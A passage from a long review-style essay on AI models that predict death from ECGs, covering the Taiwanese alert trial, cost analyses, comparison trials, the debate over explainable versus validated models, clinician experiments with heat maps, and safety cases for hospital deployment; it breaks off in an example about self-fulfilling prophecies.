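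According to Topol, the trial took place at two hospitals in Taiwan. This doesn't bias the measured effect on the patients studied, but the effect may differ elsewhere. The alerts would probably help less at a hospital that has no spare intensive care beds or already monitors its patients very closely.

Thirteen of the 16 authors, including the two who analysed the data, also have a financial interest in the result. Their institution, the National Defense Medical Center, has licensed the algorithm to Quanta Computer, and they may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use it. Such an interest could lead researchers, even unintentionally, to choose analyses that make the effect look bigger. This team had little room to do so with the main result, because they registered death within 90 days as the primary outcome before enrolling anyone. They had more room with the secondary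 results. For example, the paper highlights an increase in intensive care, which is not one of the four secondary outcomes in the registry record.

The model's weights are proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the trial with the same model unless they get access. The training code is public. According to the paper, de-identified patient data are available to researchers approved by the hospital's ethics committee, but the plan in the registry record is not to share individual data.

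The alerts probably saved lives in these hospitals. But the true reduction in deaths is more likely to be below 17% than above it. Luck and unusually attentive doctors would both have made the reduction look larger, and only the spillover to control patients would clearly have made it look smaller.

### What the alerts cost

Average medical costs over the 90 days were $6,204 per patient with alerts and $5,803 without. Hsieh, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system*, divided the extra cost by the reduction in deaths:

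cost per death avoided = extra cost per patient ÷ reduction in the risk of death

The rounded figures give $401 ÷ 0.007, or about $57,000. The published figure is $59,500, with a 95% interval from −$4,657 to $385,950. A negative cost would mean the alerts saved money as well as lives. The interval is wide because costs vary a lot between patients and the reduction in deaths is uncertain.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports favourable cost-effectiveness despite this uncertainty, but cost-effectiveness depends on how long the survivors live. The cost of $59,500 per avoided death is about $12,000 per year of life gained if each survivor gains five years, or $119,000 if each gains six months, before counting any care after day 90. The analysis isn't an independent check on the trial, because it uses the same patients and shares several authors with it.

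### How could an unexplained alert save lives?

The alerts flagged patients in danger but didn't give a reason. The score partly reflects how ill a patient is in general, so a doctor who received an alert still had to work out whether the problem was the heart, an infection or something else.

The registered secondary outcomes suggest what the team thought doctors might do. Besides cardiovascular deaths, those outcomes were drugs for abnormal rhythms within 12 hours, blood tests for electrolytes (salts that affect the heartbeat) within three days, and heart examinations within a week. The abstract reports that high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and Hsieh and colleagues found higher spending on intensive care and medication in the alert group.

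Intensive care may explain much of the benefit. For example, an alert might prompt a doctor to re-examine a man on a ward with pneumonia who seems stable, find that his blood pressure is falling and move him to intensive care, where nurses can respond within minutes if he gets worse. The doctor doesn't need to know what the network detected in the man's ECG. Lin told Merschel that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, because doctors would have given the others intensive care anyway.

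This would also explain why most of the avoided deaths seem to have had non-cardiac causes. Among high-risk patients, cardiac deaths fell by 2.2 percentage points, less than a third of the total reduction of about 7 points.

But the trial doesn't show which part of the care lowered mortality. The authors write that the precise means by which the alerts worked "are to be fully elucidated", and Topol calls this the trial's main limitation. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who took no part in the study, suggested to Merschel that the AI predictions might matter less than the extra time and testing doctors gave some patients. He said that closely watched patients tend to do better.

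### Would a sham alert settle it?

One way to test Khera's suggestion would be to send the same message about patients chosen at random. Suppose that the extra attention prevents 30% of deaths in whoever receives it, and that a hospital can send 100 alerts for every 1,000 patients. The trial's approximate death rates then give:

| Who gets the 100 alerts | Deaths expected without alerts | Deaths prevented |
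|---|---|---|
| Patients with the highest scores | 23 | 7 |
| Patients chosen at random | 4 | 1 |

In this example, Khera is right that the attention saves the patients, but the forecast still matters because it directs the attention to those most likely to die. If sham alerts worked as well as real ones, the forecast would add nothing.

Sham alerts would be hard to justify. They would mislead doctors, who could then give an intensive care bed to someone who doesn't need it. If the researchers warned doctors that some alerts were random, the doctors would take the real ones less seriously. Researchers also couldn't use sham alerts to separate the effects of intensive care, tests and attention, because a doctor might respond to a sham alert with any of them.

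A more useful test would compare the network's alerts with alerts from a simpler rule, such as one based on age, heart rate and a bedside score. Suppose the simpler rule picks 100 patients of whom 18 would die. The same attention would then prevent about 5 deaths instead of 7, so only the other 2 would be due to the network. This test wouldn't mislead any doctors, and it would show the hospital whether it needs the network.

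To find out which kind of care helps, researchers could randomly assign flagged patients to three groups. In the first, the doctor would get only the message. In the second, the hospital would also run a fixed set of tests. In the third, an intensive care nurse would visit within the hour.

### A forecast that made no difference

*Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea without ECGs. The trial, REVEAL-HF, included 3,124 patients in the Yale New Haven Health System. For half of them, doctors who opened the electronic record saw an estimate of the patient's risk of dying within a year. A model calculated this estimate from age, blood pressure, blood tests and similar facts.

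The forecasts made no measurable difference. The main outcome, which combined readmission within 30 days with death within a year, occurred in 38.9% of patients with alerts and 39.3% of those without, according to AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022). Prescriptions, implanted defibrillators and referrals to palliative care didn't differ either. 2 Minute Medicine's *Provision of 1-year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure* gives one-year death rates of 27.1% with alerts and 26.1% without. The trial could have missed a small benefit, but it had enough patients to make a relative reduction in deaths as large as Taiwan's 17% very unlikely.

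The model had an AUC of 0.74, so it ranked patients reasonably well, but the risks it predicted were probably too low. AJMC reports a predicted risk below 5% for about 25% of patients, 5% to 15% for about 49%, and 15% to 30% for 20%. Even if everyone in those groups was at the top of the range, and everyone else had a predicted risk of 100%, the average would be about 21%, but about 27% of the patients died. A doctor who saw a low predicted risk would have had little reason to change the patient's care.

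The alerts also worked differently. In Taiwan, a doctor got a text message about roughly one patient in ten, with a request to act. At Yale, the estimate appeared for every patient in the alert group, a median of nine times each, and doctors were asked only whether it seemed right. MDedge's *EHRs have no impact inpatient heart failure clinical choices or outcomes* reports that Tariq Ahmad, who led the Yale trial, acknowledged that many clinicians may pay little attention to such alerts.

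The Yale doctors also knew that their patients had serious heart failure, and a one-year forecast doesn't require urgent action. The Taiwanese alerts identified patients who might deteriorate within days, including some who did not look very ill. Any of these differences could explain why only the Taiwanese trial found a benefit. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that information alone is of limited use. That fits both results if the Taiwanese alert would not have worked without its request to act.

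### When a flag leads to a defined next test

A forecast of death leaves the doctor to decide what to do, whereas an actionable finding points to a particular test or treatment. For example, if an ECG model flags a patient who is likely to have a low LVEF, a sign that the heart is pumping weakly, the doctor can order an ultrasound scan. If the scan confirms the problem, there are established treatments.

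The EAGLE trial tested such a model, mostly on patients who had no reason to think their hearts were weak. Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, describe them as adults with no earlier diagnosis of heart failure who had an ECG for ordinary clinical reasons. The results appear in a report on a later trial by Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*:

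| New diagnosis of low LVEF | With AI alerts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Patients with a positive AI result | 19.5% | 14.5% |

The alerts led to one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients, or one for every 20 who had a positive result. A false alarm leads to a scan and some worry.

EAGLE measured diagnoses rather than survival. Mayo Clinic's *Research study shows the cost-effectiveness of AI-enhanced heart failure screening* reports that the screening costs $27,858 for each year of good health gained. Thao and colleagues calculated this with a model of what happens after a diagnosis, so the figure depends on assumptions about how much early treatment helps.

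Tsai and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the mortality trial, ran a similar trial on 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan. Alerts raised the share of patients newly diagnosed with an LVEF of 50% or less within 30 days from 1.1% to 1.5%, even though doctors didn't do more scans. In the alert group, doctors scanned 231 of the 629 flagged patients and found a low LVEF in 79, while in the control group they scanned 248 of the 583 flagged patients and found a low LVEF in 50. Tsai and colleagues think doctors chose whom to scan more carefully, perhaps because they consulted cardiologists more often.

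Deaths within 30 days hardly differed (4.3% with alerts and 4.5% without; hazard ratio 1.00). This shows that a correct and useful finding doesn't always reduce deaths in the short term. It doesn't contradict the mortality trial, because the alert was for a different problem and heart failure drugs may take more than a month to affect survival.

The benefit can come much faster when the AI detects an emergency. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review, describes another Taiwanese trial, which tested ECG alerts for a type of heart attack in which an artery is blocked. The alerts cut the median time from arriving in the emergency department to having the artery reopened from 96 minutes to 82.

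Researchers know what doctors should do after a low-LVEF alert, but they have not shown that the alerts help patients live longer. In one trial of the mortality alerts, fewer patients died, but researchers don't know which of the doctors' actions were responsible.

### Trials still to come

AIRE, Imperial College London's survival model, ranks patients well in some populations, but its effect on their care is untested. In October 2024, Digital Health's *NHS to trial AI tool that predicts health risks and early death* (2024) reported that trials would begin at two London hospital trusts in 2025. Fu Siong Ng, the cardiologist who leads the work, said the important next step was to test whether such models improve patients' outcomes. The National's *Britain's NHS to trial superhuman AI system that predicts early death risk* (2024) reported that the trials would start in mid-2025 and that the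 model was expected to be in use across the NHS within five years. Rey wrote in a later press release, *AI-enhanced ECG can spot patients at risk of dangerous ‘heart block’ condition*, that the trials were planned for late 2025.

By September 2026, Ng's team had an NHS study under way to test whether AI can detect heart failure and valve disease in the ECGs of 590 patients in London and Bristol, according to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *AI tool that can spot heart disease in less than 2 seconds* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention AIRE or forecasts of death. The registry entry copied in DecenTrialz's *Prospective Evaluation of AI-ECG for SHD Detection* describes an observational study in which doctors do not see the AI's results, so the study can measure the AI's accuracy in NHS patients but can't show whether it helps them.

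The Taiwanese trial also needs an independent repeat. Of the randomised trials in a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, it was the only one to report a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. According to Merschel, 14 military hospitals in Taiwan have adopted the system, but a hospital that sends alerts for every high-risk patient no longer has a control group. Other hospitals that want the system could switch it on in a random order and compare deaths between those that have it and those still waiting. This would also avoid having the same doctors treat both groups.

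## Must a forecast be explained before doctors act on it?

Doctors in the Taiwanese trial got alerts without explanations, and fewer of their patients died. A forecast can therefore help patients even if nobody explains it. Some people still think doctors shouldn't act on an unexplained forecast, either because doctors owe patients an explanation or because they need one to notice when the model is wrong.

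The Explanation View, as Holm (2023) calls it in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, holds that a forecast must be explained before doctors act on it. The rival Validation View holds that a doctor may use an opaque model's output if the model has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and medical devices.

### The case for testing

The philosopher Alex London, a defender of validation whom Holm cites, argues that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors' own judgement can be opaque too, for example when they estimate how a drug will affect a patient much older than the trial participants.

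London also argues that explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back, until trials showed the theory was wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A died at a higher rate than the control group. London concludes that choosing a simpler model over a more accurate one puts patients at risk without evidence of a compensating benefit.

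Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, whom Holm quotes, accept that explanations can help developers but don't think explanations can justify relying on a single output. They want "thorough and rigorous validation" in many populations, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't lose out. Holm also reports the objection that doctors tend to read into a heat map whatever they would have looked for themselves. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, call the result "ersatz understanding".

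Holm replies that a simplified account can still be a real explanation. The ideal gas law, for instance, leaves out a great deal about real gases but helps people understand how they behave. That seems right in principle, but physicists know when the gas law works, while saliency maps for ECG networks have often failed researchers' tests.

### Is a model like a drug?

The comparison with aspirin is weaker than it looks. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital. A network's weights also stay the same once its developers freeze them, but its output depends on the recording it receives, and a hospital that replaces its ECG machines changes every recording at once. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, describes a network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable" in the images,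 which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than anything about the patient's body.

Drugs also affect different patients differently, but doctors can often predict how. If they know that a drug leaves the body through the kidneys, they can lower the dose for a patient with kidney failure, even if no trial included such patients. Nobody can predict in this way how an ECG network's accuracy will vary, because nobody knows which features it uses. Models that people understand less need more frequent testing, so a hospital has to measure the network's accuracy again whenever the ECG machines or the patients change.

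Unlike aspirin, a model can also become less reliable because it worked for earlier patients. Suppose a model correctly estimates a group's risk of death at 23%, doctors respond to its alerts, and only 16% die, roughly as in the Taiwanese trial. The model will then seem to overstate the risk. If developers retrain it on these records, it will learn that such ECGs are safer than they would be without an alert. This is the asthma problem again, except that the model itself prompted the treatment.

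The biggest difference is that a drug trial measures what happens to people who take the drug, while most studies of ECG mortality models measure only how well the scores match past deaths. A good match is more like a promising early result for a drug, and London notes that half of the drugs that reach the final phase of trials fail. The Taiwanese model comes closest to a tested drug, but each doctor in that trial decided what to do after an alert, whereas a drug comes with a dose.

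London's own conditions address much of this. He would restrict each model to the task it has been tested for, compare it with usual care in trials that measure patients' outcomes, and keep checking it as practice changes. These conditions are demanding enough to rule out routine use of AIRE for now, because nobody has tested its effect on patients.

### Could doctors use a model they can read?

Rudin thinks researchers should build readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She argues that a separate explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are.

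Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It has more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped her team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed faults in the data that they could correct.

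Rudin makes this claim mainly about inputs that already mean something, such as age or a blood test result. A single voltage in an ECG means almost nothing by itself, so someone has to turn the trace into meaningful features before a readable model can use it.

*The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy is lost when a model is made explainable. The team compared models that predicted death within five years using ECGs from Beth Israel Deaconess. The models used either the whole trace, the patient's typical heartbeat, or 80 numbers that an autoencoder produced to describe the shape of that heartbeat.

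| Model | What a doctor can read | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network using the ten-second trace | Nothing | 0.87 |
| Network using one typical beat | Nothing | 0.84 |
| Network using the 80 numbers | The numbers, but not how the network combines them | 0.81 |
| Weighted sum of the 80 numbers | How each number changes the risk | 0.76 |
| SCAN | The same, plus how a typical beat changes as risk rises | 0.72 |

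The best readable model, a weighted sum, had an AUC 0.11 below the full network's, which is a large loss. About 207 of every 1,000 patients in this collection died within five years. If doctors accepted false alarms for 10% of the survivors, the full network would flag about 130 of those 207 deaths and the weighted sum about 80. These are rough estimates that assume the scores of those who die and those who live each follow a bell curve of the same width.

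A readable model might lose less accuracy if it included heart rate and rhythm as separate inputs, which this one didn't. Some of the lost accuracy may also have come from shortcuts that a hospital would be better off without. Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest that the full network may use details that the autoencoder discards, such as pacemaker spikes or electrical noise from muscles.

Geisinger's model based on standard ECG items came much closer to the accuracy of its neural network, but the model was too complicated to follow easily. How much accuracy doctors give up for an explainable model therefore depends on how much of the model they need to be able to follow.

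Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Going by Patlatzoglou and colleagues' results, it wouldn't ban ECG networks. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. This would be easy to follow and useful for ECG models, since researchers often don't compare them with anything simpler. Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest that rigorous testing may be the better safeguard where accuracy matters most.

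### What do doctors and patients need reasons for?

Holm's main argument for explanations is that doctors and patients should make decisions together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranks this option above the others. Holm accepts that a doctor may sometimes rely on a model only because it has proved accurate, but he thinks decisions like this one require more than accuracy.

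An opaque system that recommends treatments is open to the strong objection that it can leave patients without a reason for their treatment, but an ECG mortality model only gives a forecast. If a high score leads to an ultrasound that shows a badly narrowed heart valve, the doctor can give the narrowed valve as the reason for operating. The patient lacks a reason only if the treatment is based on the score alone.

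Doctors may also need to know a model's reasons to contest an error. Rudin points out that it is hard to combine an opaque score with information the model didn't have. Suppose a man's heart is beating fast because he has just run up the stairs. With a readable model, the doctor could see how much his heart rate had added to the score and discount it. With an opaque one, the doctor could let him rest for ten minutes and record another ECG. If the score drops, the first one probably reflected the exertion. But this works only for factors a doctor can change, and the patient's age isn't one of them.

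Fairness can be another reason to prefer a readable model. According to HealthExec's report, Babic and colleagues accept that a fair procedure may be worth some loss of accuracy. This could apply when two patients need the last intensive care bed, because the family of the patient who doesn't get it can reasonably ask why.

### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read about patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

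Each participant judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. The team used an ordinary model for three of the six and a deliberately biased one for the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The team randomly assigned about half of the participants to also see heat maps of the areas that had most influenced the model.

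| Help given | Accuracy | Change from working alone (73.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model and heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model and heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered participants' accuracy far more than the ordinary ones raised it, and the heat maps hardly helped. Adding them to a biased model raised accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps might have lowered accuracy slightly or prevented a good part of the harm. Even at the top of that range, participants would have been about 4 points less accurate than when they worked alone.

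According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps showed the biased models responding to features such as low bone density. These maps should have been easy to check because doctors know that pneumonia is in the lungs, but a map for an ECG mortality model can't be checked as easily.

Explanations have done better in some other experiments. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that they made users more accurate, but the AI's advice in that experiment was always correct, so even a meaningless explanation would have raised accuracy if it persuaded people to follow the advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations of specific image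 features than with comparisons to typical examples. It also cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited from explanations but experts did not.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The prediction clearly helped, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. A fuller explanation can even make a system harder to understand, as clinicians found with a breast cancer system in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024).

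The evidence on ECGs comes mostly from asking clinicians for their opinions. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians tend to find saliency maps "somewhat helpful", mainly as reassurance, and seldom change a patient's care because of them. Most of the clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024) didn't mind whether an AI explained its reading of an ECG as long as it was highly accurate. Some pointed out that there is no time to study a computer's reasons in an emergency.

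Clinicians' behaviour may not match what they say, however. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites earlier work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. It also reports that people often followed wrong AI suggestions unless the software made them stop and think. Asking doctors for their own forecast before showing them the score might therefore protect patients better than a map would.

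In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers secretly replaced the explanations for ten cases with scrambled ones and watched how doctors' decisions changed. ECG researchers could run a similar test by giving some doctors, without their knowledge, an explanation map made from a different patient's trace. If those doctors trusted the forecast as much as doctors who saw the correct map, the maps would be giving doctors confidence without helping them judge whether the forecast was right.

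### A normal ECG and a high score

Suppose a 60-year-old man has an ECG before a hernia operation. A physician reads it as normal, but a model like Geisinger's flags him as high-risk. In the Geisinger preprint, 21% of the normal ECGs that the model flagged came from patients who died within a year, compared with about 3% of all normal ECGs. The 21% is an average that includes people who may have been much older or sicker than he is, so his doctor shouldn't treat it as his personal risk, but it is high enough to take seriously.

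The doctor should first check that the ECG belongs to the patient and that the electrodes were placed correctly, then repeat it. If the score stays high, the doctor can ask about breathlessness, fainting and weight loss, examine the patient, check his blood pressure and order blood tests. A heart ultrasound would also be reasonable. The doctor should also look for problems outside the heart, because these scores partly reflect illness in general. None of this requires knowing why the score is high. If it turns out to be a false alarm, the patient will have lost some time and may have worried.

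Obermeyer made a similar point about his team's model for sudden cardiac death, telling Scientific American that "you don't have to believe the AI at all" to use it for choosing whom to test further. This is nearly right. A doctor doesn't have to accept the forecast for any one patient, but does have to believe that flagged patients are more likely than others to have something wrong. Otherwise, using the model to choose whom to test would be no better than choosing at random.

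The doctor also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, a problem Gardner raised about Geisinger's model. Suppose the man's heart rate is 95, near the top of the normal range, and the doctor therefore puts his risk at 6% instead of 3%. The flag raises a 3% risk to 21%, which multiplies the estimated odds of death by about 8.6. Applying the same multiplier to a 6% risk gives 35%. But if the network's output already fully reflects his heart rate, his risk is still 21%. Because the network is opaque, the doctor can't tell how much of the extra 14 points is double counting.

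The tests may find nothing. Imagine 100 such patients, of whom 21 will die within the year. If the tests find a serious problem in 13 of those 21 and in 8 of the other 79, then 79 patients will have clear results, and 8 of them will die. Their risk of death is about 10%, still three times the average for people with normal ECGs. These test results are invented, but they show why a clear result shouldn't make the doctor ignore the score. The doctor could see the man again in a few months, repeat the ECG and tell him which symptoms to report at once.

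Doctors need more than a score to justify actions that can harm a patient who was never in danger, such as implanting a defibrillator, prescribing long-term medication or cancelling a needed operation. A test that finds something treatable could justify them, as could a trial showing that patients chosen by the score benefit from the treatment. Neither requires anyone to explain how the network works. Doctors should be especially careful about using a high score as a reason to withhold treatment, because most flagged patients survive the year.

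A low score can also be dangerous, because Geisinger's network missed more than half of the deaths among patients with normal ECGs. A doctor who sent someone with chest pain home because of a low score would be relying on the model for something it does badly.

In all of these cases, a doctor decides whether to act on the score. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling argument against opaque systems that act autonomously, but doesn't extend it to all medical AI without explanations. The argument would apply to a hospital that let the score cancel operations automatically.

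### What should the patient be told?

The man agreed to an ECG before surgery and probably didn't expect a forecast of his death. Ideally, the hospital would tell patients beforehand that a computer model will also analyze the trace, which may lead to further tests. Patients could then say how much they want to know about the result.

If the doctor orders tests because of the score, the man should know that. The doctor could tell him that his ECG looks normal, but that a computer program has put him in a group with a higher risk of serious illness. If he wants a number, the doctor could say that in one American study about one in five people in that group died within a year and about four in five did not, and that his own risk could be quite different. The raw score would mislead him, because it isn't a probability.

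He should also hear that nobody knows what the program detected. Holm argues that patients may not be well placed to consent to treatment if they don't know how certain a diagnosis is or why a treatment is recommended. Admitting that the reason is unknown helps the man judge how much weight to give the forecast. If a doctor pointed to a coloured stretch of the trace as the reason for the forecast, that explanation might be false.

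The doctor can still explain what each test checks for and what will happen if it finds something. The patient decides whether to have the tests. He might want every possible test, or he might prefer to have his hernia repaired and come back in three months.

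## What would a safety case for using such a model have to show?

A doctor who gets one unexplained high score can repeat the ECG and look for a cause, but a hospital that wants to send such scores to all its ward doctors has to show in advance that the alerts will do more good than harm. Engineers in industries where failures can kill people often do this by writing a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

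### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim about what is safe, for what purpose and where, evidence such as test results or a trial, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim.

For example, a hospital might claim that its alerts will still work after it replaces its ECG machines. As evidence, it could record 200 patients on both the old and new machines, ten minutes apart, and compare the scores. It would argue that a patient's risk hardly changes in that time, so matching scores mean the new machines haven't affected the model's scores. Once this argument is written down, a critic can look for gaps, such as whether any of the 200 patients had a pacemaker.

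AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. The table shows how its six stages apply to an ECG alert.

| Stage | What the team would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describe the wards, the ECG machines, the doctors' role and the harm a wrong score could do |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn "don't miss patients who are close to death" into measurable limits |
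| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check ECGs that represent those wards |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it |
| 5. Verification | Check the finished model against the limits |
| 6. Deployment | Connect the model to the hospital's systems and test them together |

The team may have to go back one or more stages. If verification shows that the model misses most deaths among patients with pacemakers, the team needs to get more ECGs from those patients or narrow its claim.

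For a cancer screening system, Hawkins and colleagues expect the second stage to set acceptable rates of true and false positives. Those rates should reflect how well human experts do the same task and how closely somebody checks the output. For a ward alert, the model might have to flag at least half of the patients who would die within 90 days, but no more than 10% of all patients.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on performance and robustness, so an opaque model can go through all six of its stages. Completing them is a lot of work, though. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a car system that brakes for pedestrians, reports that the process produced 34 pieces of evidence.

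AMLAS also covers only the machine-learning component. It takes the acceptable level of risk as given, and it can't show that doctors will respond well to an alert. The safety of using an ECG mortality model depends in large part on how doctors respond, so the hospital needs a wider safety case that includes the AMLAS one.

### An outline case for ward alerts

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model like the one in the Taiwanese trial. When an adult on a general ward has an ECG and the model's score is in the top 10%, the ward doctor gets a request to examine the patient within the hour. The doctor then decides what to do. The statement of intended use specifies the model version and the types of ECG machine, and it excludes decisions to discharge patients or limit their treatment.

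The main claim is that sending these messages on these wards prevents more harm than it causes. It rests on four smaller claims:

1. The model picks out high-risk patients on these wards.
2. Doctors' responses help those patients.
3. The hospital has controlled the known hazards.
4. The hospital would notice if any of this stopped being true.

The Taiwanese trial is evidence mainly for the first two, and only for hospitals similar to the ones it studied. For the third, the hospital needs a list of hazards.

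| Hazard | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| False reassurance from a low score | Don't show scores below the threshold | Doctors may treat the lack of a message as good news |
| Needless tests | Examine the patient first, and require another finding before any risky test | Some cost and worry, and a rare complication |
| Alert fatigue (doctors ignoring alerts because they get too many) | Limit the total number of alerts and track response times | Responses may still slow down over the years |
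| Worse performance in some groups | Measure sensitivity and calibration in each group | Small groups have too few deaths to measure |
| A change of ECG machine | Block scores from machines that the hospital has not tested | The tests may miss rare problems |
| Care withheld because of a high score | Forbid this use and review decisions to limit treatment after an alert | A score may influence a doctor who doesn't record it |

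### How big are the hazards?

The Taiwanese control group gives a rough idea of the danger from low scores. Of 1,000 patients without alerts, about 23 of the 100 with high scores died within 90 days, as did about 20 of the other 900. Nearly half of the deaths were among patients the model would not have flagged.

Alerts prevented about 7 deaths per 1,000 patients. That benefit would disappear if 27 unflagged patients died instead of 20 because doctors watched them less closely. The death rate among unflagged patients would rise only from 2.2% to 3.0%, which a ward could easily miss. The trial counted deaths among all patients, so its result already includes any such harm. But it lasted only months, and doctors who have relied on alerts for years might be less watchful.

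*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), which presents the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) current policy, discusses this tendency to rely too much on an automated system, called automation bias. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no prompt came. Hiding low scores prevents only the first kind of error. The FDA adds that the bias gets worse in emergencies, when people have less time to consider other information.

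Needless tests are a smaller problem if the tests are safe. About 77 of the 100 flagged patients would survive the 90 days without an alert. If doctors sent 30 of the 100 for a test that seriously harms one patient in 500, it would cause 0.06 serious complications per 1,000 ward patients, compared with 7 deaths prevented. An invasive procedure that harms one patient in 20 would cause 1.5, so the hospital has to control what doctors do after an alert as well as the alert itself.

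Doctors in the trial got only about one alert a week, but a hospital may soon run several ECG models. If five models each flag 5% of patients, and their flags are unrelated, about 23% of patients will set off at least one alert. A limit on alerts should therefore cover all the models together.

Poor performance in a small group of patients is hard even to detect. To measure sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points, researchers need roughly 100 deaths in the group. At a death rate of 4.3%, that takes about 2,300 patients. If the group makes up 5% of the hospital's patients, the study needs about 46,000 patients, nearly three times as many as the Taiwanese trial had. Most hospitals would have to pool their records to reach that number. A safety case should list the groups for which the model's accuracy is still unknown.

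Problems caused by a new ECG machine can show up much sooner. If the model normally flags 10% of ECGs but flags 14% of the first 500 from a new machine, the increase is unlikely to be chance, and the hospital can investigate before it has any data on deaths. This check would miss a machine that made the model flag the wrong patients while still flagging 10%, so the hospital should also record some patients on both machines and compare the model's results.

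Changes in hospital policy can matter as much as changes in equipment. Hawkins and colleagues note that models predicting death among intensive care patients with COVID-19 are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which depend on how many beds are free. If a hospital opened a new unit and moved its sickest ward patients there, the patients left on the wards would differ from those the model was tested on.

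### Forecasts that make themselves true

The most serious hazard in the table is that doctors give up on a patient because of a high score. If the patient then dies, the forecast looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people use it to choose treatment, and shows that such a model can harm patients.

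Their main example is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

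With invented numbers for 100 patients of each type, the result might look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

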